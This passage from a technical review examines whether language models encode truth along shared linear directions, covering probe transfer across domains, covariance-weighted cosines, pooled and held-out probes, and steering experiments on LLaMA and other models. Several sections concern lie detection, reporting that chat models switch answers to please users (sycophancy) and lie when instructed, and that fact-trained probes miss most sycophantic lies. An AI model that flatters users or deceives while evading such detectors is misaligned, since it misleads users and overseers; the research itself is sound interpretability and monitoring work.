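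Their probe uses the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream. They trained a preliminary probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, kept the best one or two heads for each training dataset, and joined their outputs into one vector. The final probe is linear, but its direction spans many layers, so its success is weaker evidence for a truth direction within any one layer. Probes on the residual stream scored at least 3 points lower.

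The table gives average accuracy on the three unseen tasks.

| Model | Mass-mean probe | Logistic regression | Asking the model | Text probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | 70.5% | 69.2% | 64.8% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA-2-13b-chat | 73.9% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7b | 77.1% | 72.2% | 59.1% | 64.3% |

Accuracy on unseen tasks generally rose with the number of training tasks. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the variety of the examples mattered much more than their number. This is consistent with each dataset having its own misleading regularities, which cancel out over many datasets while a shared direction remains.

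The advantage over simply asking the model is less impressive, at only 1.2 points for LLaMA-2-13b-chat. For the smaller LLaMA model, the mass-mean probe beat asking by one or two points on the question-answering datasets, and most of its lead came from summaries and sentence completions. Much of the large gap for Mistral-7b exists because that model, which has no chat training, answers badly when asked.

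Much of what a probe can learn is also specific to a dataset. When Liu and colleagues added examples from the test datasets to the training data, logistic regression's accuracy on LLaMA-2-7b-chat rose from 69% to 79%.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had three models of up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, and another language model judged each answer against a reference answer. Three datasets test general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), one tests reading comprehension, one tests biology, and two contain arithmetic word problems. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe to tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, using the activation at the token that ends the answer.

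The probes for general knowledge worked on each other's datasets, but those for biology and arithmetic did not transfer well. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, while the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had one above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosines also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the activation's numbers. For most pairs of datasets, the two probes had less than 15% of these numbers in common.

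Calling directions "orthogonal" is an overstatement when their cosines can be as high as 0.5. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B would almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so a cosine of 0.3 would indicate a real shared component, even if not a large one.

Azizian and colleagues' labels also have a different meaning, because they mark whether the model's own answer was right. A wrong trivia answer often means that the model doesn't know the fact, while a wrong arithmetic answer may come from a slip in a long calculation. A probe could detect unfamiliar names in trivia and a muddled calculation in arithmetic. The directions for "likely to be wrong" would then be unrelated across the two tasks, even in a model that represents the truth of statements in its input along a single direction.

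### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues returned to statements with fixed truth values and varied the kind of truth. Four of their five datasets contain about 1,200 statements each, and the ethics dataset contains 4,000.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
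| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | A description of an action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". |

They presented each statement to Llama-3.3-70B as if the model had just written it. For most kinds of truth, the user's message was "Please tell me a fact." They trained logistic regression probes on the activations at layer 33 of 80, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind, and probes for any one of the five generalized well to the other four. The probe for definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

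Peter Pan can't fly in the real world, so successful transfer to fiction suggests that the direction marks whether a statement is correct in its context, not only whether it describes reality. However, a probe could score above chance on four of the datasets just by detecting negation, because Gemini-3-Pro, which generated them, made some of the false statements by inserting "not" or "no" into true ones. Such a probe could not reach 0.99, because many of the false statements change a number or a name instead.

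Ying and colleagues added two datasets in which the truth and the user's wishes can differ. The first tests sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. Then they asked again, adding an introduction in which the user claimed to be an expert and proposed an answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to a different one proposed by the user, and as honest if the user proposed the original answer and the model repeated it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone cannot distinguish lies from honest replies.

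In the second dataset, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues labeled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these two datasets, so for sycophancy they barely separate lies from honest answers. Some of the difficulty may come from the format, because whether a reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" is true depends on a question earlier in the conversation.

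Expectation-inverted statements are labeled with the reverse of factual truth, so a direction that tracked factual truth regardless of the user's request would have an AUROC near 0 on them, while one that tracked compliance with the request would have an AUROC near 1. The probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored near neither value, which suggests that the instruction to be dishonest disrupts the direction they rely on. The probe trained on expectation-inverted statements came closer to a reversal, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. If its training data had been given factual labels, it would have scored about 0.72.

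Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe, and they conclude that a general truth direction exists even where transfer between pairs of domains fails.

### Why an ordinary cosine can mislead

Ying and colleagues also explain why directions that look unrelated can still transfer. If a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, they define

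cos_Σ(a, b) = (a · Σb) / √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)]

The ordinary cosine has the same form without Σ. The covariance Σ gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary widely and almost none to directions with little variation. This weighting matters because the activations in these datasets vary mostly along fewer than 200 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights along the other dimensions can take almost any value without affecting its classifications.

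Take two probes with weights a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear to be nearly opposite. But suppose that the first number in the activations has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of only 0.01, with no correlation between them. Then

a · Σb = 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91

a · Σa = b · Σb = 1 + 9 × 0.01 = 1.09

and the weighted cosine is 0.91/1.09 ≈ 0.83. The two probes would give similar scores to nearly every statement.

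Ying and colleagues compared both kinds of cosine with the AUROC of probes trained on one domain and tested on another. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98) and the ordinary cosine for 56%. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine accounted for at least 95% and the ordinary cosine for 1% to 55%.

The near-perfect fit follows partly from how the measure is defined. The expression a · Σb is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores. The second probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly always right there, so a probe that agrees with it must also be nearly always right. Because the measure requires this second probe, it cannot predict transfer to a domain without labels. It does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence against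 a shared direction.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference directions for correct answers to science questions (ARC), biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17. They infer that the models have nearly independent directions for different kinds of correct answer.

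Yet in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where all the cosines were below 0.16, choosing answers with the ARC direction was 20.4 points more accurate on the biology questions than choosing the most probable answer. The direction computed from the biology questions gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues computed it from only 10 to 30 questions and consider the estimate noisy. Such noise pushes a cosine toward zero even if the underlying directions are the same.

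The rest of their results fit better with separate directions than with a single shared one. In the three smallest models, the ARC direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction raised it by 38 to 45. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most natural continuation of a passage, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. However, HellaSwag barely tests truth, and its own direction also lowered accuracy in two of the three models.

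### Does one probe for every domain mean one shared direction?

The inference from a successful pooled probe to a shared direction is tempting but invalid. Suppose that true and false statements in domain A differ only along a vector e₁, and those in domain B only along a perpendicular vector e₂, both of length 1:

domain A: true statements at e₁, false ones at −e₁

domain B: true statements at e₂, false ones at −e₂

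A probe trained on A alone uses e₁ and gives every statement in B a score of 0, so it does no better than chance there. A probe trained on both domains can use w = e₁ + e₂, which gives

w · e₁ = 1 and w · e₂ = 1

All the true statements now score 1 and all the false ones score −1, even though the two domains have nothing in common. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many such vectors, so the same thing can happen with more domains.

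Pooling can work even when domains conflict. If the true statements in B instead lie at −e₁ + 0.5e₂, the probe trained on A misclassifies every statement in B. But w = e₁ + 4e₂ scores true statements in A at 1 and true statements in B at −1 + 2 = 1.

A probe that sums separate directions picks up noise from each of them. With k domains, the distance between true and false scores shrinks by a factor of √k relative to the noise. If the noise in every direction has a standard deviation of 0.3, pooling ten unrelated domains lowers accuracy from nearly 100% to 85%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, accuracy stays above 99.9%. A pooled probe that is as accurate as the single-domain probes is therefore evidence of a shared direction only when the noise is large enough that summing separate directions would noticeably lower accuracy. Ying and colleagues' probes were already close to perfect within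 each domain, so their data may not be noisy enough.

Azizian and colleagues found that a similar sum works on real activations. Adding the weights of their seven separate probes gave a probe that did about as well across the seven datasets as one trained on all of them at once. They take this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, but the result alone is not evidence of that, because adding seven copies of the same direction would work just as well. However, their separate probes transferred poorly between many of the datasets, so much of the sum's success must come from parts of the directions that the datasets do not share.

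### Leaving a whole domain out

A better design trains the pooled probe on every domain except one and tests it on that one. In the example, the probe e₁ + e₂ would give a score of 0 to every statement in a third domain that varies only along e₃. A probe can beat chance only if the new domain overlaps with at least one training domain. It doesn't have to overlap with all of them, so the test is stricter when none of the training domains closely resembles the test domain.

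Liu and colleagues used this design when they held out three whole tasks, so their 70% is evidence of a shared component. Azizian and colleagues also used it, training on six datasets and testing on the seventh, and their probes did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. Even the best weighted sum they found of the six other directions, with weights chosen using the seventh dataset's labels, did worse than that dataset's own probe. This shows that much of the seventh direction is specific to its dataset, but it is compatible with some overlap with the other six.

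Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran the same kind of test on answers supplied by the benchmarks. They trained one set of probes only on TruthfulQA and another on three datasets other than the test dataset, then measured AUROC on science questions (SciQ), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and claims to verify (FEVER).

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three other datasets |
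|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Every model improved by at least 0.1 except the GPT-2 models, which are much older and smaller. A sum of unrelated directions could not produce these gains. They are some of the best evidence that the directions for different benchmarks overlap, even where a probe trained on a single benchmark fails.

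The averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, because its examples have a different structure. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while those trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The evidence for a shared truth direction therefore comes from datasets that resemble each other more than they resemble HaluEval.

Results for lies are similar. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in Ying and colleagues' experiments, using six datasets. Five contain lies and honest answers that the model gave in different situations, and the sixth presents each statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.98 on that dataset and 0.73 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers scored below chance. Training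 on five datasets together raised the AUROC on the one left out to 0.85.

More varied questions do not always produce a better direction. Al Zami and colleagues also computed directions from the model's activations while it played honest and deceptive characters. A direction based on ten families of questions scored 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the best single family.

Ying and colleagues left whole domains out when they trained on one kind of truth and tested on another, so their evidence for a direction shared by the five ordinary kinds stands. The pooled probe, however, was trained on examples from every domain, including sycophancy. Its success shows that one direction can classify sycophantic answers together with everything else, but not that sycophantic answers and factual statements share a representation of truth. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums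 of specific ones, and that this could explain why adding a general direction to the activations did not make the model favor correct answers.

How well probes transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. In a Llama model, the probes beat the majority-class baseline by 18.9 points on the dataset they were trained on and kept 81% of that margin on the others. In Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average.

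Transfer can also be one-way. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, but the trivia probe scored only 0.587 on the sentence task. This could happen if the two probes' directions share a component but only the trivia direction also has a large component specific to its own task, which would add noise to its scores on the sentence task.

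### Removing general and specific directions in turn

Ying and colleagues also tried to separate the general directions from the specific ones, using a procedure they call stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection).

1. Train a probe on all the domains together and save its direction.

2. Remove every activation's component along that direction, then train a new probe on what remains. Repeating this gives a series of perpendicular directions that each work across all the domains.

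3. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitions, empirical facts and fiction, to remove the directions that only these share.

4. Train a probe on each domain separately, using what is left of the activations.

The first general direction was least accurate on logical statements (85%) and reached 100% on a scenario in which the model lies about insider trading. The next four directions also worked across domains. With these directions removed, probes for single domains were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on most others. The activations therefore contain domain-specific information about truth, which the good transfer between the five ordinary kinds of truth had hidden.

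The objection to the pooled probe also applies to the directions from the first two steps. In the two-domain example, removing e₁ + e₂ leaves true statements in A at (½, −½) and those in B at (−½, ½), so no second direction could classify both domains. Finding five general directions rules out this simplest arrangement. But five such directions could also be found if each domain had several directions of its own, or if removing a probe's weights left some of the truth information behind.

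A second experiment gives better evidence of overlap. Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase all the information a linear probe could use to classify one domain of truth, then retrained the probes for the other domains. The retrained probes were still nearly perfect on their own domains, so no domain depended entirely on what it shared with the erased one. But transfer collapsed between some pairs of the remaining domains and was unaffected between others. This suggests that the erased domain had shared a direction with some pairs but not others, since domains with only private directions would not have transferred to each other in the first place.

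The researchers summarized these patterns by fitting a model in which each group of domains can have its own shared subspace. The fit gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to one shared by all domains or ones specific to a single domain. The model simplifies by treating a probe's performance as the sum of contributions from separate subspaces. Still, partial overlap accounts for both the successful and the failed transfers, which neither a single universal direction nor a set of unrelated directions can do.

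### Chat training moves sycophancy away

Sycophantic answers were closer to other kinds of falsehood before chat training. Ying and colleagues tested probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements on sycophantic answers. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. The directions were also less similar after chat training.

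Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers trained the probes with a much heavier penalty on large weights. Even in the base models, probes transferred much worse to sycophancy than between ordinary kinds of truth.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison cannot show whether either one causes the other, because training that rewards agreement with users could produce both. Either way, anyone using a probe trained on facts to detect lies will miss most cases in which a chat model gives in to a user.

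### Facts, arithmetic and reasoning steps

The domains in these studies differ in difficulty as well as in kind. Poulis and colleagues deliberately varied difficulty by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
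| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

They also used negations and conjunctions of the city statements and a harder counting task with two countries and six cities. False equations are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate is not enough to reject them.

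A probe trained on equations with one operation at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B transferred to factual statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on city statements, their negations and their conjunctions. The equations contain no words, so this is one of the largest differences in subject matter across which a truth direction has generalized.

Additional steps reduced performance more. The probe for one-operation equations did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations still scored below 0.65 on three. Among the counting tasks, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. The two-city task can be solved without real counting, by checking that both cities are in France. Performance began to fall with lists of three cities, where this shortcut is no longer available.

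The hardest tasks are weak evidence against a shared direction, because probes had trouble with them even after training on them. True and false equations with three operations were thoroughly mixed in the activations. An 8-billion-parameter model may never work out the answer to such an equation without writing out steps, in which case its activations would contain no truth value for a probe to read. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own judgments, which could have settled this. Counting over five cities is a clearer failure of transfer, since a probe trained on that task reached 0.82. But the harder statements are also longer, so length could explain some of the loss.

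### Asking the model to judge correctness

In the experiments described so far, Poulis and colleagues gave the model each statement on its own. They then repeated the experiments with the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the final colon. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. Probes trained without the question were less accurate when it was present. Accuracy fell sharply in some layers for city statements and their negations, and it fell in general for the counting tasks. Replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth was readable, so the punctuation mark does not explain the change.

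Including the question improved some transfers. The one-operation probe's average AUROC on the three kinds of city statement rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred only weakly without the question, reached 0.96. Transfer to the harder counting and arithmetic tasks remained poor.

One explanation is that the question prompts the model to judge whether each kind of statement is true and to represent that judgment in the same way. Another is that the activation just before the answer already encodes the word the model is about to output, so the probe may be detecting that the model will say "yes". Poulis and colleagues also tried instructions that asked for TRUE or FALSE, and others that asked for a judgment the model could give as yes or no. The resulting directions were closely aligned, so the probe is unlikely to depend on a particular word. It could still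 be detecting that the model is about to agree, whether the answer is "yes" or "TRUE".

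## Changing a model's truth judgments by adding the direction

The fourth premise is that the model's output depends on the truth direction. Testing this requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output, because a probe's accuracy cannot show whether the dependence exists.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a truth probe's weights alone were a poor guide to what Gemma-2-9B used to produce its True/False answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors called features. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's score by 16% but changed only 6% of the model's answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the answers shifted the score by 5% but changed 12% of the answers.

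### Where the model might store a judgment

Marks and Tegmark's activation patching experiment also suggests where the model might store a judgment. They swapped activations from the Toronto sentence into runs on the Chicago sentence, making a separate swap for every combination of token and layer. The prompt gives two labeled examples (Tokyo is in Japan, TRUE, and Hanoi is in Poland, FALSE) before the claim about Chicago. For each swap, they measured log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), where P is the model's probability for each word as the next token.

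In LLaMA-2-13B, swapping activations shifted the model's verdict when done at the city's name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop) or the end of the prompt. The end of the statement is the best candidate for a stored truth value, because at the full stop the model has processed the whole claim but not yet the words that prompt a verdict. At the city's name, the model has not yet processed "Canada", so the activations probably represent only which city the sentence is about. At the end of the prompt, the model is already preparing its next word. When Marks and Tegmark converted these activations directly into next-word predictions, the top candidates included "true", "True" and "TRUE".

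Patching alone cannot show that these activations store a truth value, because it copies everything that differs between the two sentences. The activations at the full stop might store only the pair "Toronto, Canada", and the model might only later compute whether the statement is true. Adding a direction learned from many other statements is a stronger test, because that direction contains nothing specific to Toronto.

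### Adding the direction step by step

1. Train a probe on statements about one subject, such as cities, and take its direction θ. The model receives these statements alone, without a request for a verdict.

2. Scale θ so that it carries the average false statement to the average true one, as judged by the probe: p(μ⁻ + θ) = p(μ⁺).

3. Give the model a statement about another subject and ask for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark used Spanish translations, after two solved examples ("fruta" means "goat", FALSE, and "carne" means "meat", TRUE).

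4. While the model runs, add θ to the activations at the end of the statement if it is false, or subtract θ if it is true.

5. Measure P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), average it over the statements, and compare it with the average without the intervention.

*MURANO* repeated the experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, adding θ at two token positions around the full stop in each of layers 8 to 14. Each layer passes on what it receives, so the seven additions at each position accumulate. Unless the model counteracts them, the total shift by layer 14 is about seven times θ, which may be much larger than the normal gap between false and true statements.

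Marks and Tegmark report the outcome as a normalized indirect effect (NIE), the share of the gap between the model's judgments of true and false statements that the intervention closes. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the NIE for false statements is

NIE = (D after adding θ − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and adding θ moves the false ones from −0.8 to 0.475. Then

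NIE = (0.475 + 0.8) / (0.7 + 0.8) = 1.275 / 1.5 = 0.85

For true statements, the calculation is reversed. If subtracting θ lowers their average from 0.7 to −0.755, the NIE is 1.455 / 1.5 = 0.97. An NIE of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones, or called true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally does false ones. Because the NIE uses average probabilities, a value of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the verdicts flipped.

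An intervention that only stopped the model from telling true statements from false ones would also have a substantial NIE. If every statement ended up with D = 0, the two NIEs in this example would be 0.8/1.5 = 0.53 and 0.7/1.5 = 0.47. They add up to 1 whenever all statements end up with the same D. A sum well above 1 therefore means that adding and subtracting θ push the verdict in opposite directions.

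### Results on Spanish translations

Each cell in the table gives the NIE for turning false statements into TRUE, followed by the NIE for turning true statements into FALSE.

| Direction learned from | 13B, mass-mean | 13B, logistic | 70B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities + negated cities | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.61, 1.00 |
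| Larger than | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.67, 1.01 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| Larger than + smaller than | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.66, 1.03 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.46 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from cities and their negations closed 85% of the gap for false statements and 97% for true ones. These add up to 182%, far more than damage to the model's judgment could produce. The direction came from statements about geography but changed the model's judgments about Spanish vocabulary, so it transfers across topics as an intervention as well as a classifier.

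In August 2026, *MURANO* obtained 0.88 and 0.98 for the same direction using its own code, which makes an error in the original calculation unlikely. The reproduction covered only this mass-mean direction and used the same model and datasets, so it does not show whether the result holds for other models or prompts.

Marks and Tegmark do not report results for a random direction of the same length, which would show how much an arbitrary shift changes the model's truth judgments. Cho and colleagues ran this control with Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA. They learned a direction from 200 questions and tested it on the other 617, comparing the strongest shift along the direction with the strongest shift against it. The difference was 9.1 percentage points for the learned direction, −0.8 for a random direction, and −0.3 for a direction perpendicular to the learned one. Neither of the last two differences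 was statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect therefore depends on the choice of direction, though it is much smaller than Marks and Tegmark's, and both sets of questions come from one benchmark.

### Why probes of similar accuracy have different effects

Logistic regression and mass-mean probes classify the Spanish translations about equally well. But in LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction trained on statements about cities and their negations had normalized indirect effects (NIEs) of only 0.33 and 0.52.

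Part of the reason lies in the scaling. A mass-mean direction needs none, because adding μ⁺ − μ⁻ to μ⁻ gives exactly μ⁺. A logistic probe with weights w needs the multiple cw for which w · (μ⁻ + cw) = w · μ⁺, so

c = w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / |w|²

The vector cw is the projection of the mean difference onto w, so it is shorter than the mean difference unless w points the same way. In the earlier worked example, the means were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the best classifier had weights (1.30, −0.94), 36 degrees from the truth axis. Here cw is about (1.31, −0.95), and adding it to the average false activation gives (0.31, −0.95). The probe gives this point the same score as the average true statement. But the activation has moved only 1.31 of the 2 units between the means along the truth axis, or 66%, and it has also moved 0.95 units in a direction unrelated to truth. The percentage is the squared cosine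 of the angle between w and the truth axis, so at 60 degrees it would be 25%.

Differences in length do not fully explain why the logistic direction has a smaller effect than the mass-mean direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* used interventions of equal length on LLaMA-2-13B, and the logistic direction still had a smaller effect. As in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, tilting the direction away from unrelated features helps to classify statements but not to change the model's judgment.

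The difference between the methods is much smaller in LLaMA-2-70B. The logistic direction from cities and their negations was slightly better than the mass-mean direction at shifting the model's judgments of true statements toward FALSE (1.00 against 0.95), but worse at shifting its judgments of false statements toward TRUE (0.61 against 0.81). Because another probe on the same data may find a more effective direction, a weak effect from one probe is poor evidence against the fourth premise.

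### Truth or likely text

The table's last row is a serious problem for the claim that θ represents truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from the control with likely and unlikely text had NIEs of 0.70 for false statements and 0.54 for true ones, even though it was learned without truth labels and the probe had poor accuracy on factual statements.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test explains this. Truth and text probability are closely correlated in the Spanish translations, so the model could be using its estimate of how likely the sentence is. Intervening on these statements cannot fully separate the two explanations. Repeating the intervention on the negated translations could, because the true statements there are usually less probable than the false ones. A truth direction should still move false statements toward TRUE, while a direction for likely text should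 have no effect or the opposite effect.

Text probability is a less convincing explanation in the larger model. The likely-text direction had an NIE of 0.68 for false statements but only 0.27 for true ones. An intervention that only disrupted the judgment could also reach their total of 0.95. The direction from cities and their negations scored 0.81 for false statements and 0.95 for true ones.

The number comparisons also suggest that something besides truth contributes to the effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on Spanish translations, but in LLaMA-2-13B it lowered the mass-mean NIEs from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. In the earlier model of these data, the direction from "larger than" alone is 2(T + B) and the direction from both is 2T, where T represents truth and B the order of the numbers. Both directions contain the same amount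 of T, so if that model is right, much of the original effect came from B, even though the Spanish statements contain no numbers to order. B would then have to include something else that influences LLaMA-2-13B's truth judgments. Marks and Tegmark found the drop surprising and did not explain it. It does not occur in LLaMA-2-70B.

The output thus depends on directions that transfer between subjects, as the fourth premise requires, but these experiments do not show that the truth component of each direction causes this effect.

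### The judgment or the answer word

All of Marks and Tegmark's interventions use one prompt format, in which the model answers TRUE or FALSE. Adding θ might therefore make the model more likely to output "TRUE" without changing how it represents the statement. This is less plausible because the probe's training statements had no question or answer after them. But a direction that marks a sentence as acceptable could still make a positive word more likely later.

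The design of Jayabahu's game could test whether adding the direction changes the model's truth judgments or only promotes a particular word. The prompt assigns a random letter to each possible answer and changes the assignment on every trial. If L meant "true" on one trial and "false" on the next, a direction that only promoted a particular word could not produce consistent verdicts. Jayabahu used this design to study what probes detect, but did not use it to test interventions on the activations.

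*Truth-value judgment in language models* uses another method that does not depend on the answer word. It gave LLaMA-2-13B science questions, each with a premise such as "December is during the winter for New York" and a proposed answer that the premise supports or contradicts. It then moved the premise's activations toward "false" and measured how true the proposed answer appeared along the same direction. This measure fell by up to about ten percentage points for supported answers and rose for contradicted ones. If the model had only carried the shift forward to later tokens, the measure would have fallen for both. The effect therefore depended on how the two sentences relate in meaning, which is good evidence that later processing uses the direction. This evidence concerns later activations, not the words the model outputs.

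*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* measured words other than verdicts. It shifted the activation just before a statement names its object, as in "The city of Riga is in", and compared the change in the probability of the correct word ("Latvia") with the change for a random one. The effect differed between correct and random words across 16 models and three datasets. Its size, in standard deviations, was 0.155 for the mean difference, 0.411 for the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues and 0.439 for the paper's own probe. (The paper abbreviates this measure as NIE too, for "normalized interaction effect", but it is not comparable with Marks and Tegmark's.)

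The mean difference, which worked best on verdicts, was the least effective of the four directions in this test. One reason may be that it comes from completed statements, while the test intervenes before the statement has a truth value. The measure also uses absolute values, so it shows that a shift affected correct words differently, but not that a shift toward "true" made them more probable. The test is evidence that truth directions affect more than TRUE and FALSE, but not that they make a model more truthful.

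### Removing the direction

Adding the truth direction θ to a model's activations can change whether the model judges a statement true. Researchers remove a direction to test how much the model's judgments normally depend on it. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely and removed the general truth direction at layer 20. This changed 18.1% of its True/False answers, compared with 0.7% when they removed 16 random features. Most answers stayed the same even though the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Other directions may carry the same information, or the model may have computed many answers before layer 20.

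When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features important to both the probe and the answers, 86 of 800 answers changed from True to False and 4 from False to True. The model had originally answered True 710 times, so 12% of its True answers changed, compared with 4% of its False ones. This difference seems to support the suspicion that the direction promotes the word "True", though less strongly than the raw counts do. Because the model answered True to 89% of the statements, its answers depended little on whether the statements were true, and the experiment may therefore understate how much the direction matters in ordinary judgments.

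### A route the model does not normally use

An intervention can also succeed by activating a connection that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a very small network. In a numerical version of the example, the network turns an input x into h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so the input affects the output only through h₃.

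Suppose researchers run the network with x = 1 and patch in values from a run with x = −1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). This lowers h₁ and h₂ by 1 each, and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the correct output for x = −1. The direction looks as if it represents x, even though copying h₁ and h₂ over completely would not change the output, because h₂ is 0 in both runs.

It is therefore a warning sign when editing one direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation has almost none. LLaMA-2-70B shows a similar mismatch. For Spanish translations, patching the end of the statement had no clear effect, but adding truth directions there gave NIEs of up to 1.03. The comparison is not exact, because Marks and Tegmark patched one activation at a time but added θ to many at once. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also points out that, in the earlier work on this illusion, even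 a direction that passed the checks had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In LLaMA-2-13B, patching and adding a direction both worked at the end of the statement, so the results for that model are safer evidence that the model normally uses information stored there.

### General and specific directions

The directions in these experiments mostly come from one or two datasets. Ying and colleagues tested whether the more general directions from their stratified procedure also influence a model. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, pairing each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a direction at layer 15 and measured the change in

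log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Adding directions specific to one domain raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds by about 5%. Adding the general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, which worsens the odds by about 7%. The general direction made both answers more probable, but raised the wrong one more. The domain-specific directions that improved the odds mainly made the wrong answer less probable.

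The effects were largest where the model already strongly favored the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Where the model favored the wrong answer, the interventions had almost no effect. They therefore changed the model's confidence but rarely, if ever, corrected a mistake.

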